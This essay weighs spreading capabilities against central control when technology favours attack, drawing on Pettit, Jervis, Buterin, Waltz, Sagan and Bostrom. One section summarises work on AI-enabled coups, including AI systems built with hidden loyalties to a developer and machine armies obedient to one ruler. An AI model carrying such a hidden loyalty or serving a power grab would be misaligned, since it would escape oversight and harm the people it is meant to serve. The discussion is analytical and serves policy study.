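# Can Spreading Capabilities Prevent Domination When Technology Favours Attack?

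## Freedom as non-domination, equal power and the balance between attack and defence

In the republican tradition of political philosophy, domination means being exposed to another's power to interfere with you at will, whether or not they ever use it. One way to prevent it is diffusion, which means spreading capabilities, and control over them, among many independent people and organisations so that nobody is strong enough to become anyone else's master. Diffusion runs into difficulty when a technology enables its users to kill or ruin very many people and leaves the victims no good way of stopping them, because spreading it removes the single master but also increases the number of people who can do such damage.

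The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a pessimistic conclusion from this difficulty, which he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. He argues that some technologies may require far stronger policing or global governance. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and others reply that better defences can make wide access safe. Much of the disagreement now concerns artificial intelligence, which may make it easier to attack computers and work with dangerous pathogens, but also easier to defend against these threats. Following the argument requires an account of what makes a person unfree, which comes from republican philosophy, and a way to compare attack with defence, which comes from the study of war.

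### The kindly master

Republicanism here means a tradition of political thought that runs from the Roman republic through Machiavelli to the English and American revolutionaries, not the programme of any party. The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit has done more than anyone to turn it into a contemporary theory. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit recounts that the Romans used the word *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on the will of a master. They contrasted the slave with the *liber*, the free person, who could make their own choices within a standard range of matters, regardless of what anyone else wanted.

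Suppose a slave has a kind master, who has every legal right to whip him, sell him or forbid him to marry, but does none of these things. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, this slave is largely free. Republicans think that conclusion is absurd, and a variant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* shows why. In the variant, the slave learns over the years to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, so the master interferes less and less. If freedom is non-interference, the slave grows freer as he gets better at pleasing his owner, although his position in law and in fact has not changed.

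Pettit makes the same point in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) with an image borrowed from Isaiah Berlin, who held that a choice is free when all the doors are open. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Anyone who walks through an open door then does so by permission, and the doorkeeper's will is ultimately in charge. An employer who lets a worker speak out at election time, but could dismiss her for it, is in the same position as the doorkeeper. Such power matters even when nobody exercises it, because it gives the weaker party a reason to be careful, to flatter and to ask first, and makes her choices depend on someone else's continuing goodwill. Pettit's rough criterion for a free person is that she can look others in the eye without their power over her giving her good reason for fear or deference.

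Some critics reply that this is an obscure way of talking about security. They think people want a low probability of interference, and that the kindly master matters only because he might change his mind, or die and leave the estate to a cruel son. Republicans answer that the two ideals lead to different remedies. Someone who cared only about the probability could try to improve the master's character, whereas a republican would want to reduce his power. The disagreement also matters for dangerous technology. If someone has the means to kill thousands of people but is very unlikely to do so, republicans hold that the low probability does not settle whether those people are free.

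On Pettit's definition, to dominate someone in a choice is to have the ability to interfere in it on a relatively discretionary basis, which he spells out as "with little or no difficulty or danger". This qualification avoids the odd conclusion that everyone dominates everyone within arm's reach. A passer-by who could hit you does not have that ability in full if you could fend them off or a court would punish them. Domination therefore comes in degrees, and there are two ways to reduce it without changing anyone's intentions: making interference harder, or making it more dangerous for the person who interferes.

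Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) distinguished two routes to non-domination. The first is to make people's resources more equal, so that those who were at another's mercy can defend themselves. The second is to place power under constitutional control, so that law and public institutions stop anyone, including officials, from interfering at will. Spreading capabilities follows the first route, while central control of dangerous technology follows the second if the controller is itself constrained in this way.

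### Three ways to compare attack with defence

Whether equal resources protect anyone depends on what the resources can do. Scholars of international politics have worked on this question for longer than philosophers have, because states have no common government to protect them. The classic treatment is the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which describes how many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

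The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and Jervis's article defines that advantage in more than one way. In his basic definition, attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He then separates two narrower questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar that an opponent spends on forces for attack. The second is whether, with the forces that both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow.

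The answers often agree, but for nuclear weapons they differ. Jervis takes it as generally agreed that no defence against these weapons is possible, so no amount spent on shielding cities can offset a dollar spent on missiles. Yet striking first gains nothing if the victim's own missiles survive in hardened silos, and protecting those missiles costs much less than threatening them. He calls the result a triumph of deterrence, with the same effects as if defence were stronger. Nuclear weapons therefore favour the attacker when the aim is to protect the population, but the defender when the aim is to protect the means of retaliation.

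The sense that suits the present subject is the one about money, with harm in the place of conquest. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as a ratio, setting the cost of the forces that an attacker needs to take territory against the cost of the forces that the defender has deployed. Few of the people who worry about engineered viruses or attacks on power grids worry about territory, so the ratio used here is this:

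balance = cost of causing a given harm ÷ cost of preventing or containing it

A value well above one favours the defender. If window bars cost £50, and a burglar needs £500 worth of tools and time to get past them, the balance is ten. A technology is offense-dominant when the value is far below one, so that causing the harm costs much less than preventing or containing it. A brick is offense-dominant against a shop window, since it costs almost nothing and a steel shutter costs far more. Most shop windows still stay intact, because few people want to break them, and a person who does can break only one at a time, often in front of witnesses. A low value is therefore not catastrophic by itself, and much depends on how large the harm is and who can cause it.

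The ratio is also hard to know in advance. Before 1914 most European decision makers believed that attack had the advantage and that the next war would be short, with limited losses, but trenches and machine guns gave defence the advantage. Britain and France then expected defence to remain dominant, while Germany looked for ways to overcome it. Jervis, writing in the 1970s, gives the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 as an example. Early analyses suggested that missiles costing $20,000 could destroy tanks costing half a million, a ratio of twenty-five to one in the defender's favour, but later studies raised enough doubt that he declined to give a verdict. The balance can also shift as spending grows. In the simple models of *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, more investment helps the attacker when both sides spend little and the defender when both spend a great deal.

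Jervis thought that equals are safe when defence has the advantage and dangerous to each other when offence does. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* complicates the second claim with a later model in which states fare worst somewhere between the two extremes. States in the model still fare best when defence is strong, and the case for equal power depends on that part of Jervis's view.

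### Two neighbours

Suppose two neighbours, Ruth and Owen, live far from any police station. Owen is strong and well off and has friends nearby. Ruth is poor and alone, and her door has no lock. Owen could take whatever he liked from her house, but he never has. Ruth still asks his permission before she cuts down a tree or invites guests, and she laughs at his jokes. Her position is a milder version of that of the slave with the kindly master.

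Now give Ruth means like Owen's. She builds a wall, fits a lock, buys a dog and makes friends of her own. A little algebra shows what has changed. Let *G* be what Owen would gain from a successful raid, *C* what the attempt costs him, and *p* the chance that it succeeds against her defences. Let *q* be the chance that Ruth, or someone acting for her, is afterwards able to hit back and knows whom to hit, and let *L* be how much Owen would mind. The raid is a bad bargain for him when

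*pG* < *C* + *qL*

If *G* is 100 and *L* is 50, then before the change Owen loses 5 by attempting the raid, which succeeds nine times in ten and brings reprisal one time in ten. His expected gain is 90 and his expected loss is 10. After the change he loses 20 by attempting it, and it succeeds four times in ten and brings reprisal eight times in ten. His expected gain is now 40 and his expected loss is 60. Owen's character has not changed, but he can no longer raid Ruth with little difficulty or danger, so she can stop laughing at his jokes. She has gained no hold over him, because he still has his own wall.

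Three conditions protect Ruth in this story. She can parry an attack or at least survive it, which keeps *p* down and leaves someone to retaliate. She can tell who attacked her; otherwise *q* would be almost zero however many friends she had. And Owen has a house, a body and a reputation to lose, so *L* is large. These conditions can partly substitute for one another. A perfect wall would protect Ruth even from an anonymous raider who feared nothing, but without a wall she depends entirely on identifying her attacker and on his fear of retaliation.

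Equal weapons alone would not have been enough. Suppose that Ruth and Owen each own a pistol and neither has a wall. Whoever fires first probably wins, so each has a reason to shoot on suspicion, and one could kill the other out of fear even though neither wished the other harm. Jervis sees the same pressure when a policeman meets a suspect in a dark alley who seems to be holding a weapon. Elsewhere he compares fortifications to the .45-calibre pistol of the American West and calls them the "great equalizer" of some periods. The comparison overlooks that a fortress stops an attack, while a pistol can only deter one by threatening retaliation.

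### When one act can harm millions

Suppose next that both neighbours acquire a mass-harm capability, which is the ability of one person, group or state to kill or ruin very many people. In this case, it is an engineered virus that spreads easily and has no vaccine yet. A holder is anyone who has the virus and can release it without another's consent.

Parrying fails first, by definition, if the technology is offense-dominant. An attacker needs few resources to release a virus, but protecting everyone it might reach takes a great many, and most of those people have no quarrel with the attacker and no warning. Surviving an attack is also harder for individuals than for states, because a country can lose a city and still respond, while the people killed there can't. Jervis draws this contrast by noting that "people are easy to kill" and citing Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal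 of ruin in a nation".

Nuclear deterrence shows that an attack can be deterred even when defence against it would fail. But Jervis was describing two superpowers, each with missiles that would survive a first strike, a homeland that its rulers did not want to lose, and little doubt about where an attack would come from. With a virus, or an attack through computer networks, how easily attackers can be identified and how much they have to lose depend on how many people hold the capability and what kind of people they are.

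Identifying an attacker gets harder as the technology spreads. If there are only two holders and one is attacked, it knows the other did it. If there are ten thousand, investigators have to rely on whatever traces the weapon leaves. Some weapons leave far more traces than others, so how much this condition weakens depends on the technology.

Fear of retaliation is the least dependable of the three. It deters governments and most individuals, who have families and plans, but not someone who expects or wants to die in the attack. Even an ordinary attacker has only one life to lose, while the harm he can do has no comparable limit. Ruth's safety depended on one man being afraid of her, but once many people have the virus, everyone's safety depends on every one of them being afraid, or decent, all of the time.

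Giving Ruth a virus too does little to fix this. It does not change *p*, because one virus does not stop another. It can give a holder more reason not to attack only if survivors could find that holder and the holder cares what happens to them, and each additional holder makes an attacker harder to find. Where the threat of retaliation does work, Ruth and Owen are equals, but each lives at the other's discretion, a relation known as mutual domination.

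## The case for spreading capabilities widely

The case for diffusion starts from the fear that one party will grow so strong that it no longer needs anyone else's consent. In his essay *Balance of Power* (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin argues that this fear is more justified now than it used to be. He worries about governments as well as companies, and he begins with economies of scale, the advantages an organisation gets from being large.

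### How a small lead grows

If one firm has a size of 110 and its rival a size of 100, and both grow by 10 per cent a year, the larger firm stays 10 per cent ahead. But if growth rates rise in proportion to size, so that a firm of 100 grows by 10 per cent a year and a firm of 110 by 11 per cent, then after ten years the larger firm reaches about 989 and the smaller about 613. The lead has grown from 10 per cent to 61 per cent, even though the smaller firm has made no mistakes. It is still exactly one year behind, as it was at the start, but both firms now grow much more in a year.

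If leads compound like this, we might expect one company or empire to have swallowed everything long ago. Buterin argues that two things used to hold leaders back. Large organisations are inefficient, because their departments quarrel and their managers lose track of what is happening far below them. Ideas also spread, as employees left and took their knowledge with them, and competitors bought the leader's products and took them apart. Copying can shrink a lead quickly. If the smaller firm in the example also closes half of the gap each year by copying, the lead falls below 3 per cent within two years.

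Buterin thinks that both brakes have weakened. Automation allows a small staff to run an operation that once needed thousands of people, so growth brings fewer of the old inefficiencies. Ideas spread faster than ever, but control over the resulting products does not spread with them. A farmer who bought a tractor in 1950 could open it up, repair it and learn a good deal about how to build one, but a tractor bought today may run on software that only the manufacturer can change. Users of an online service never have the machine at all. Millions of people can therefore use a technology while one company decides what it does and who may keep using it. They are like the person in Pettit's example who walks through an open door with a doorkeeper standing next to it.

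### Sharing control as well as money

Buterin's remedies are meant to make control spread more the way knowledge does. Governments can impose common standards, as the European Union did by making phone manufacturers adopt the same charging port. They can also limit non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining or founding a rival. Programmers can publish their work under copyleft licences, which let anyone use and change a program but require anyone who distributes a changed version to publish its code on the same terms. He also favours adversarial interoperability, the writer Cory Doctorow's term for making products that work with a dominant company's products without its permission, such as cheap ink cartridges that fit an expensive brand of printer.

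Buterin prefers spreading the means of production to the seemingly simpler option of taxing the winners heavily and sharing out the money. This is because spreading them acts on the source of concentrated power, which is fast growth that one party keeps to itself. A tax on wealth may restrain billionaires, but it does not restrain an authoritarian government, which may well be the one collecting the tax. The republican account of freedom gives another reason. If Owen, the rich neighbour of the previous section, paid Ruth a generous allowance, she would be better off but would have a new reason to please him, whereas tools of her own would let her refuse him.

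Companies have less reason to build what they cannot keep to themselves, which is why patents and trade secrets exist, and it is hard to know in advance how much sharing an industry can sustain. Compulsory standards also require a government strong enough to impose them on the largest firms, so they reduce one concentration of power by relying on another. Copyleft and adversarial interoperability depend less on regulators, but they still need courts that will enforce the licence and laws that permit compatible products. Buterin accepts that widely shared capabilities can do harm, so he pairs diffusion with a programme of defensive technology.

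### A coup without soldiers

Advanced AI makes it easier to picture a single ruler dominating everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) point out that people who seize power have always needed many others to help them. Soldiers have to occupy the ministries and officials have to keep the state running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. The hardliners who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Even where the law is weak, a ruler who depends on many willing helpers cannot interfere with people entirely at will.

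AI systems that could do the work of those soldiers and officials would take this protection away. A head of state could fill the armed forces with systems that obey him personally. A developer could build a hidden loyalty to himself into systems that are later used throughout a government, and nobody would notice until he exploited it. A few people at a leading company could keep its best systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy and break into computers better than any opponent could.

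Spreading capabilities is the natural remedy for exclusive access. If courts, legislators and rival companies have systems of similar ability, plotters in one company face opponents who can resist them. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties, which is much more cautious than giving them to everyone. Sharing does less about the other two dangers, obedient machine armies and models with hidden loyalties. Giving civilians capable AI assistants does not remove the military power of a machine army, and a model with a hidden loyalty becomes more dangerous as more people adopt it, unless somebody discovers that loyalty.

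Supporters of open-weight models would go further. The developers of such a model publish its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it and no one can recall it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power in the organisations with full access to the models and leave everyone else with whatever restricted version those organisations chose to offer. A company that offers a model through its website can cut off a user at any time, by its own choice or under government pressure. Losing access would be a nuisance for most customers but could matter a great deal to an opposition party before an election.

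How well these models serve as a counterweight depends partly on how far they trail the best closed ones and partly on who has the computing power to run them. A group with a hundred thousand times as many chips as its opponents can run roughly a hundred thousand times as many copies of the same model. Publishing a model's parameters gives people an independent tool but no chips to run it on, so it does not make them equals. The tool may still be worth having. Under Pettit's test, domination depends on whether someone can interfere with little difficulty or danger, and the weaker side can sometimes make interference difficult or dangerous without matching the stronger side's power.

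### Waltz's case for more nuclear states

Nuclear weapons are a harder test for diffusion than AI models, because most uses of AI models are harmless, while nuclear weapons exist to destroy things and nobody has a good defence against them. The best-known argument that their spread could make the world safer is in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz.

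Waltz relies mainly on the threat of retaliation. He thinks nuclear weapons make that threat so severe that a weak country does not need to match a strong one. In the algebra of the two neighbours, suppose that Owen's attack is certain to succeed, that he would gain 100 and lose nothing in the attack itself, but that he would lose 10,000 if his neighbour retaliated. Attacking would then leave him worse off on average if the chance of retaliation were above 1 per cent.

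This is also why Waltz thinks nuclear war is harder to stumble into than conventional war. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped to win, although they believed their forces were evenly matched. Leaders in a conventional war can be wrong about who will win and still expect to survive defeat, but leaders who face nuclear weapons do not know whether they will survive. A small error in estimating how many cities they would lose hardly matters. Waltz sees little reason for them to fight when they can't win much and might lose everything.

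Waltz's remarks on blackmail bear most directly on domination. He thinks nuclear threats had more effect when only one country could make them. President Truman's threats may have helped move Soviet troops out of Azerbaijan in 1946. Once two or more countries have nuclear weapons, nobody can be sure how the others will respond to a threat, even one against a country that has none. A second country that acquires the weapons therefore weakens the first country's power over third countries as well as over itself. Waltz allows that a nuclear threat may still work for a country that has already invested troops and suffered losses in a war, as the United States had in Korea by 1953. But he does not think it is an easy way for a country to get what it wants.

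Countries with their own weapons also depend less on a protector. Britain and France could rely on the American arsenal for protection, but they doubted that Americans would risk their own cities to save European ones. Their small forces gave them some say in a decision that might kill their people. Waltz accepts that the superpowers kept far greater economic and military resources, and he expected the world to remain divided between two great powers however many small arsenals appeared. But once a weaker state has its own weapons, others can no longer attack or coerce it at little risk to themselves.

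Waltz argues that even notoriously erratic rulers respond to danger, though many people who accept this reasoning for established powers worry about such rulers. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped provoking Britain once it seemed that Britain might send troops, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya limited his clashes with Egypt in 1977. Waltz notes that more than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and he doubts that any government would risk losses on that scale to destroy an enemy. He suspects that much of the fear about new nuclear states comes from an old imperial habit of thinking that foreigners are less rational.

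### Sagan's reply

The strongest reply came from another political scientist, Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a book also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. In his chapter, *More Will Be Worse*, a revision of a 1994 article, Sagan argues that Waltz treats a state as if it were one sensible person, when in practice large organisations look after its weapons. These organisations follow routines, settle for the first solution that seems good enough and protect their own budgets, so what they do can differ a good deal from what would be best for the country, even without a mad dictator in charge.

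Waltz and Sagan largely agree on what stable deterrence requires. A country must not attack a rival that is still building its first weapons, each side's weapons must be able to survive a first strike, and nobody must set them off by accident or without authority. Waltz expects states to meet these conditions because doing so is plainly in their interest. Sagan looks at whether the United States met them, reasoning that a professional army under firm civilian control ought to be a hard case for his theory.

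He finds that senior American officers went on recommending preventive war long after civilian leaders had rejected it. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, came close to advising President Eisenhower to start a war before the Soviet Union could build a large thermonuclear force. Eisenhower thought that even a successful war would leave a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs recommended considering nuclear weapons for an attack on China's nuclear sites, and in 1969 the Soviet military prepared for a possible attack on China. In both cases political leaders chose not to attack.

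Sagan concedes that none of this shows the United States came close to launching a preventive war. Waltz could fairly answer that the system worked, and he thinks soldiers may be more cautious than civilians. But the American presidents' reasons for holding back do not fit his theory neatly. Truman objected on moral and domestic political grounds, and Eisenhower worried about governing the ruins, so fear of Soviet retaliation was not the only restraint. A military government might not share these reservations. Pakistan's military government attacked India with conventional forces in 1965 to take Kashmir before India could complete a military build-up.

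The record on survivable forces is more damaging to Waltz, because here the military acted plainly against the national interest. In the mid-1950s American war plans sent bombers in a crisis to bases near the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them. Regulations made the danger worse by crowding the facilities at each base together to save money on pipelines and roads. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, spotted the problem, but the bomber command resisted, and the analysts got the plans changed only by appealing to senior air force leaders. The navy's leaders did not want missile submarines because they feared losing money for traditional programmes, yet the submarines later became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal. Waltz argues that even a small force is easy to protect, since a country could hide ten real weapons among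 ten dummies. Sagan's evidence suggests that a military may neglect even an easy precaution unless outsiders insist on it.

Accidents are the third difficulty. Sagan's earlier book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes one from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. None of the people involved wanted a nuclear war, so a theory about the incentives of rulers does little to explain how close they came to one.

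Precautions against accidents can also conflict with precautions against attack. Weapons that are dispersed and ready to fire are more likely to survive a first strike, but more people have the chance to make a mistake with them. Sagan would prefer small arsenals, with the weapons kept in pieces away from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them, and with civilians in charge of the warheads. This reduces the risk of a mistaken launch, but an enemy who knew where the pieces were might be more tempted to strike first.

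The argument between Waltz and Sagan remains unsettled. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Sagan's *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* examined whether the tests would bring stability or nuclear war. The two countries fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999 and exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025, but neither used nuclear weapons. Waltz's supporters can point to how limited the fighting was. Sagan's can reply that nuclear weapons did not prevent it, and that two conflicts are weak evidence that future ones will also end without nuclear use.

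Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan an unfair fight, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. As a rough illustration, if each nuclear state independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a nuclear disaster, nine states would have about a 36 per cent chance of causing at least one in fifty years, and eighteen would have about a 59 per cent chance. Waltz would fairly object that the risk per state is not fixed, since each new arsenal may prevent wars that would otherwise have happened. This benefit may even outweigh the added risk while few states have nuclear weapons. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, is less hopeful about a world with several regional nuclear rivalries at once, and thinks that theories of rational deterrence leave out important parts of the problem.

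### What Waltz assumes

Waltz assumes there are few holders. In 1981 he counted seven nuclear states after thirty-five years, imagined there might one day be ten, twelve or eighteen, and called it fortunate that the weapons spread slowly. With ten thousand holders, the risk per holder would have to be about one in 1.1 million per year to keep the fifty-year risk at 36 per cent, the figure for nine states. The difficulty of building nuclear weapons also usefully excludes some governments. A nuclear programme needs skilled administrators and engineers for many years, and Waltz expects the most unstable governments to lack the patience to start one. A cheap and simple weapon would not exclude anyone in this way.

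Waltz also assumes that attackers can be identified and have territory to strike. He doubts that any government would risk firing a nuclear weapon anonymously, because it could not be sure of remaining unidentified. He even suggests that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to be careful what it said, in case a country that had suffered an anonymous attack chose to blame it. This is plausible when there are a dozen suspects, all of them governments with territory to strike. But his case for survivable arsenals relies on nuclear weapons being small, easy to hide and easy to carry across a border in a truck. He asks why states should be unable to hide a bomb if everybody believes that terrorists can. This supports his case for deterrence between states, but it also suggests how somebody without a state might deliver a bomb and leave no one to retaliate against.

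The remaining assumption is that holders want to survive and have something left to govern. "Rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule," Waltz writes, and this is true of nearly all rulers, including very bad ones. Some critics doubt that fear is enough even among states, and *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World* argues that lasting order requires them to build trust. Fear is much harder to rely on with a small group that has no country to lose. Waltz also thought that if weak states used their few weapons "the world will not end". That reassurance does not extend to a contagious virus, because its damage need not depend on how much of it the attacker has.

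## The vulnerable-world argument against wide access to destructive technology

Waltz's argument relied on nuclear weapons being hard to build, which kept the number of holders small. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if the atomic bomb had been easy to make.

### A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had called the idea of extracting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines the same history, except that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current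 through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard sees the danger and tries to keep the discovery secret. Few physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why they should, but telling them means more people know. Suppose he persuades President Roosevelt to close every university physics department. The dismissed physicists wonder what the secret is. Some of them work it out, and some of those tell their friends. Scientists in other countries make the discovery for themselves. Controlling the materials also fails, because a government can ban glassmaking and seize batteries but can't find every old window pane.

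In Bostrom's scenario, cities then begin to blow up. The bombers include nihilists, extortionists, people with a grudge and a few who just want to see what happens. In the ending he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, live without electricity and face constant raids by police, who may execute anyone found with bomb-making materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb. The danger returns when later generations relearn how to make sheet glass, which the bombs require.

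Real nuclear weapons are hard to build, even though the energy they release is cheap. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), estimates that electricity with the same energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Nobody could have known before physicists did the work that there was no cheap way to build a bomb.

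Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care, and nobody can put a ball back. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that inventions are not random draws. Engineers build new technologies out of old ones, so a good map of which lead to which might reveal black balls before anyone draws one. Szilard's story gives this idea some support, since he was inspired by H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about nuclear war. But Wells could not have told anyone how hard the bombs would be to make, and the thought experiment depends on that difficulty.

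### The hypothesis and its conditions

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which he thinks describes the present world, has three features:

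- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
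- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. These few are the apocalyptic residual.

Devastation here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Today, 15 per cent of the population is about 1.2 billion people, and it is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. By comparison, world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he thinks losses on this scale would be enough.

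The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. A vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous technology, and it can close again if protection becomes affordable. The world can also change its institutions, and Bostrom proposes far more surveillance and stronger global governance.

He sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many people each have a reason to do slight damage that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk and causes an unintended catastrophe.

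A Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to cause destruction and how much destruction results, and more of one can make up for less of the other. If anyone could build a hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, civilization would be vulnerable. If a small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year of work, most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would become more dangerous. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years if the same five people could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

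### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Let *N* be the number of holders and *p* the fraction of them who would attack in a given period, such as a year. (In the story of the two neighbours, *p* stood for the chance that a raid succeeds; here that chance is *s*.) The probability that a particular holder attacks and succeeds is *ps*, so the probability that this holder causes no disaster is 1 − *ps*. If the holders act independently, the probability that none of them causes a disaster is (1 − *ps*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

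1 − (1 − *ps*)^*N*

The table gives the result when one holder in a million would attack.

| Holders | Every attempt succeeds (*s* = 1) | One attempt in a hundred succeeds (*s* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 9.5% |

As long as the risk is small, ten times as many holders means about ten times the risk. With ten million holders and *s* = 1, the average number of successful attacks is ten, and having none is very unlikely. The one-in-a-million figure has not been measured, though Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any threat.

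Making everyone equally powerful fails against a Type-1 vulnerability because each new holder raises *N* without lowering *p* or *s*. Giving Ruth a virus of her own, for example, did nothing to stop anyone else's virus.

Devastating civilization sometimes takes many successful attacks. In the easy-nukes world, each bomb destroys one city, so devastation takes hundreds of bombs. But almost everyone in that world has the technology. If one in a million of its eight billion people tried to destroy a city, there would be 8,000 attackers. Even if only a tenth succeeded, they would destroy 800 cities without needing to coordinate.

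John Sotos, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), applies the same reasoning over longer periods. He assumes that a certain number of people, groups or states could each end civilization, and that each has a given probability of doing so in any year. Civilization then has an even chance of ending within about 0.7 years divided by the product of that number and that probability. For nuclear weapons, he puts the number at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia.

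To estimate how many people biotechnology might enable to end civilization, Sotos searched a database of medical papers and found nearly 180,000 people who had written at least five papers involving genetic techniques in eight years. If that many people could end civilization, it would have an even chance of lasting a thousand years only if each person's chance of ending it in a given year were no more than about four in a billion. Sotos does not claim that these scientists have such a weapon, and he notes that far fewer people engineer organisms. But the people he counted already have relevant training and might quickly acquire such a weapon if someone discovered a simple method.

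### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that holders act independently, but real attackers influence one another. Bostrom notes that after one city had been destroyed, everybody would have the idea in mind, so *p* might rise for the rest. Attackers may also work in groups. As an extreme case, suppose that ten million holders belonged to 10,000 groups of a thousand, and that each group always acted together. If one group in a million would attack, the chance of any attack would fall from near certainty to 1 per cent. But any attack would then come from a thousand people at once, which might be worse than ten separate attackers.

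It also assumes that each holder makes at most one attempt per period. An attacker who fails and stays free can try again, and someone with a one-in-ten chance of success each time has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Over longer periods, the risk also depends on whether *p* is each holder's yearly chance of attacking or the share of people who would ever attack. If every holder has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking each year and attacks always succeed, 10,000 holders have about a 39 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster in fifty years. If instead one person in a million would attack and everyone else never would, the risk stays near 1 per cent however long the same 10,000 people hold the technology, and it grows only as new people replace them.

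Holders may not be typical of the population either. Years of training and a career to protect probably make a virologist less likely than the average person to attempt mass murder, and laboratories can check whom they hire. But some people may seek out a dangerous skill because they want to do harm with it. Sotos gives the extreme case of someone who learns the technique in order to end civilization. If that person's attack is certain to succeed, civilization ends even if the other 9,999 holders are harmless.

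Nobody knows *p*, and treating a guess as a fact makes the risk look more certain than it is. Suppose that *p* is equally likely to be two in a million or zero. The average is still one in a million, but the chance that ten million holders cause a disaster drops to about 50 per cent, because if *p* is zero there are no attackers. The argument that wide access makes disaster nearly certain therefore requires both a large number of holders and confidence that *p* is not extremely small.

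### Why threats do not reach the apocalyptic residual

The threat of retaliation kept Owen away from Ruth, but it does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack and doesn't care who suffers afterwards. Bostrom therefore thinks deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology even if every attacker were certain to be caught.

Deterrence would still be useful. Most extortionists want to survive and spend the money, so fear of prison or retaliation would stop many of them. The residual consists of the people whom such threats would not deter.

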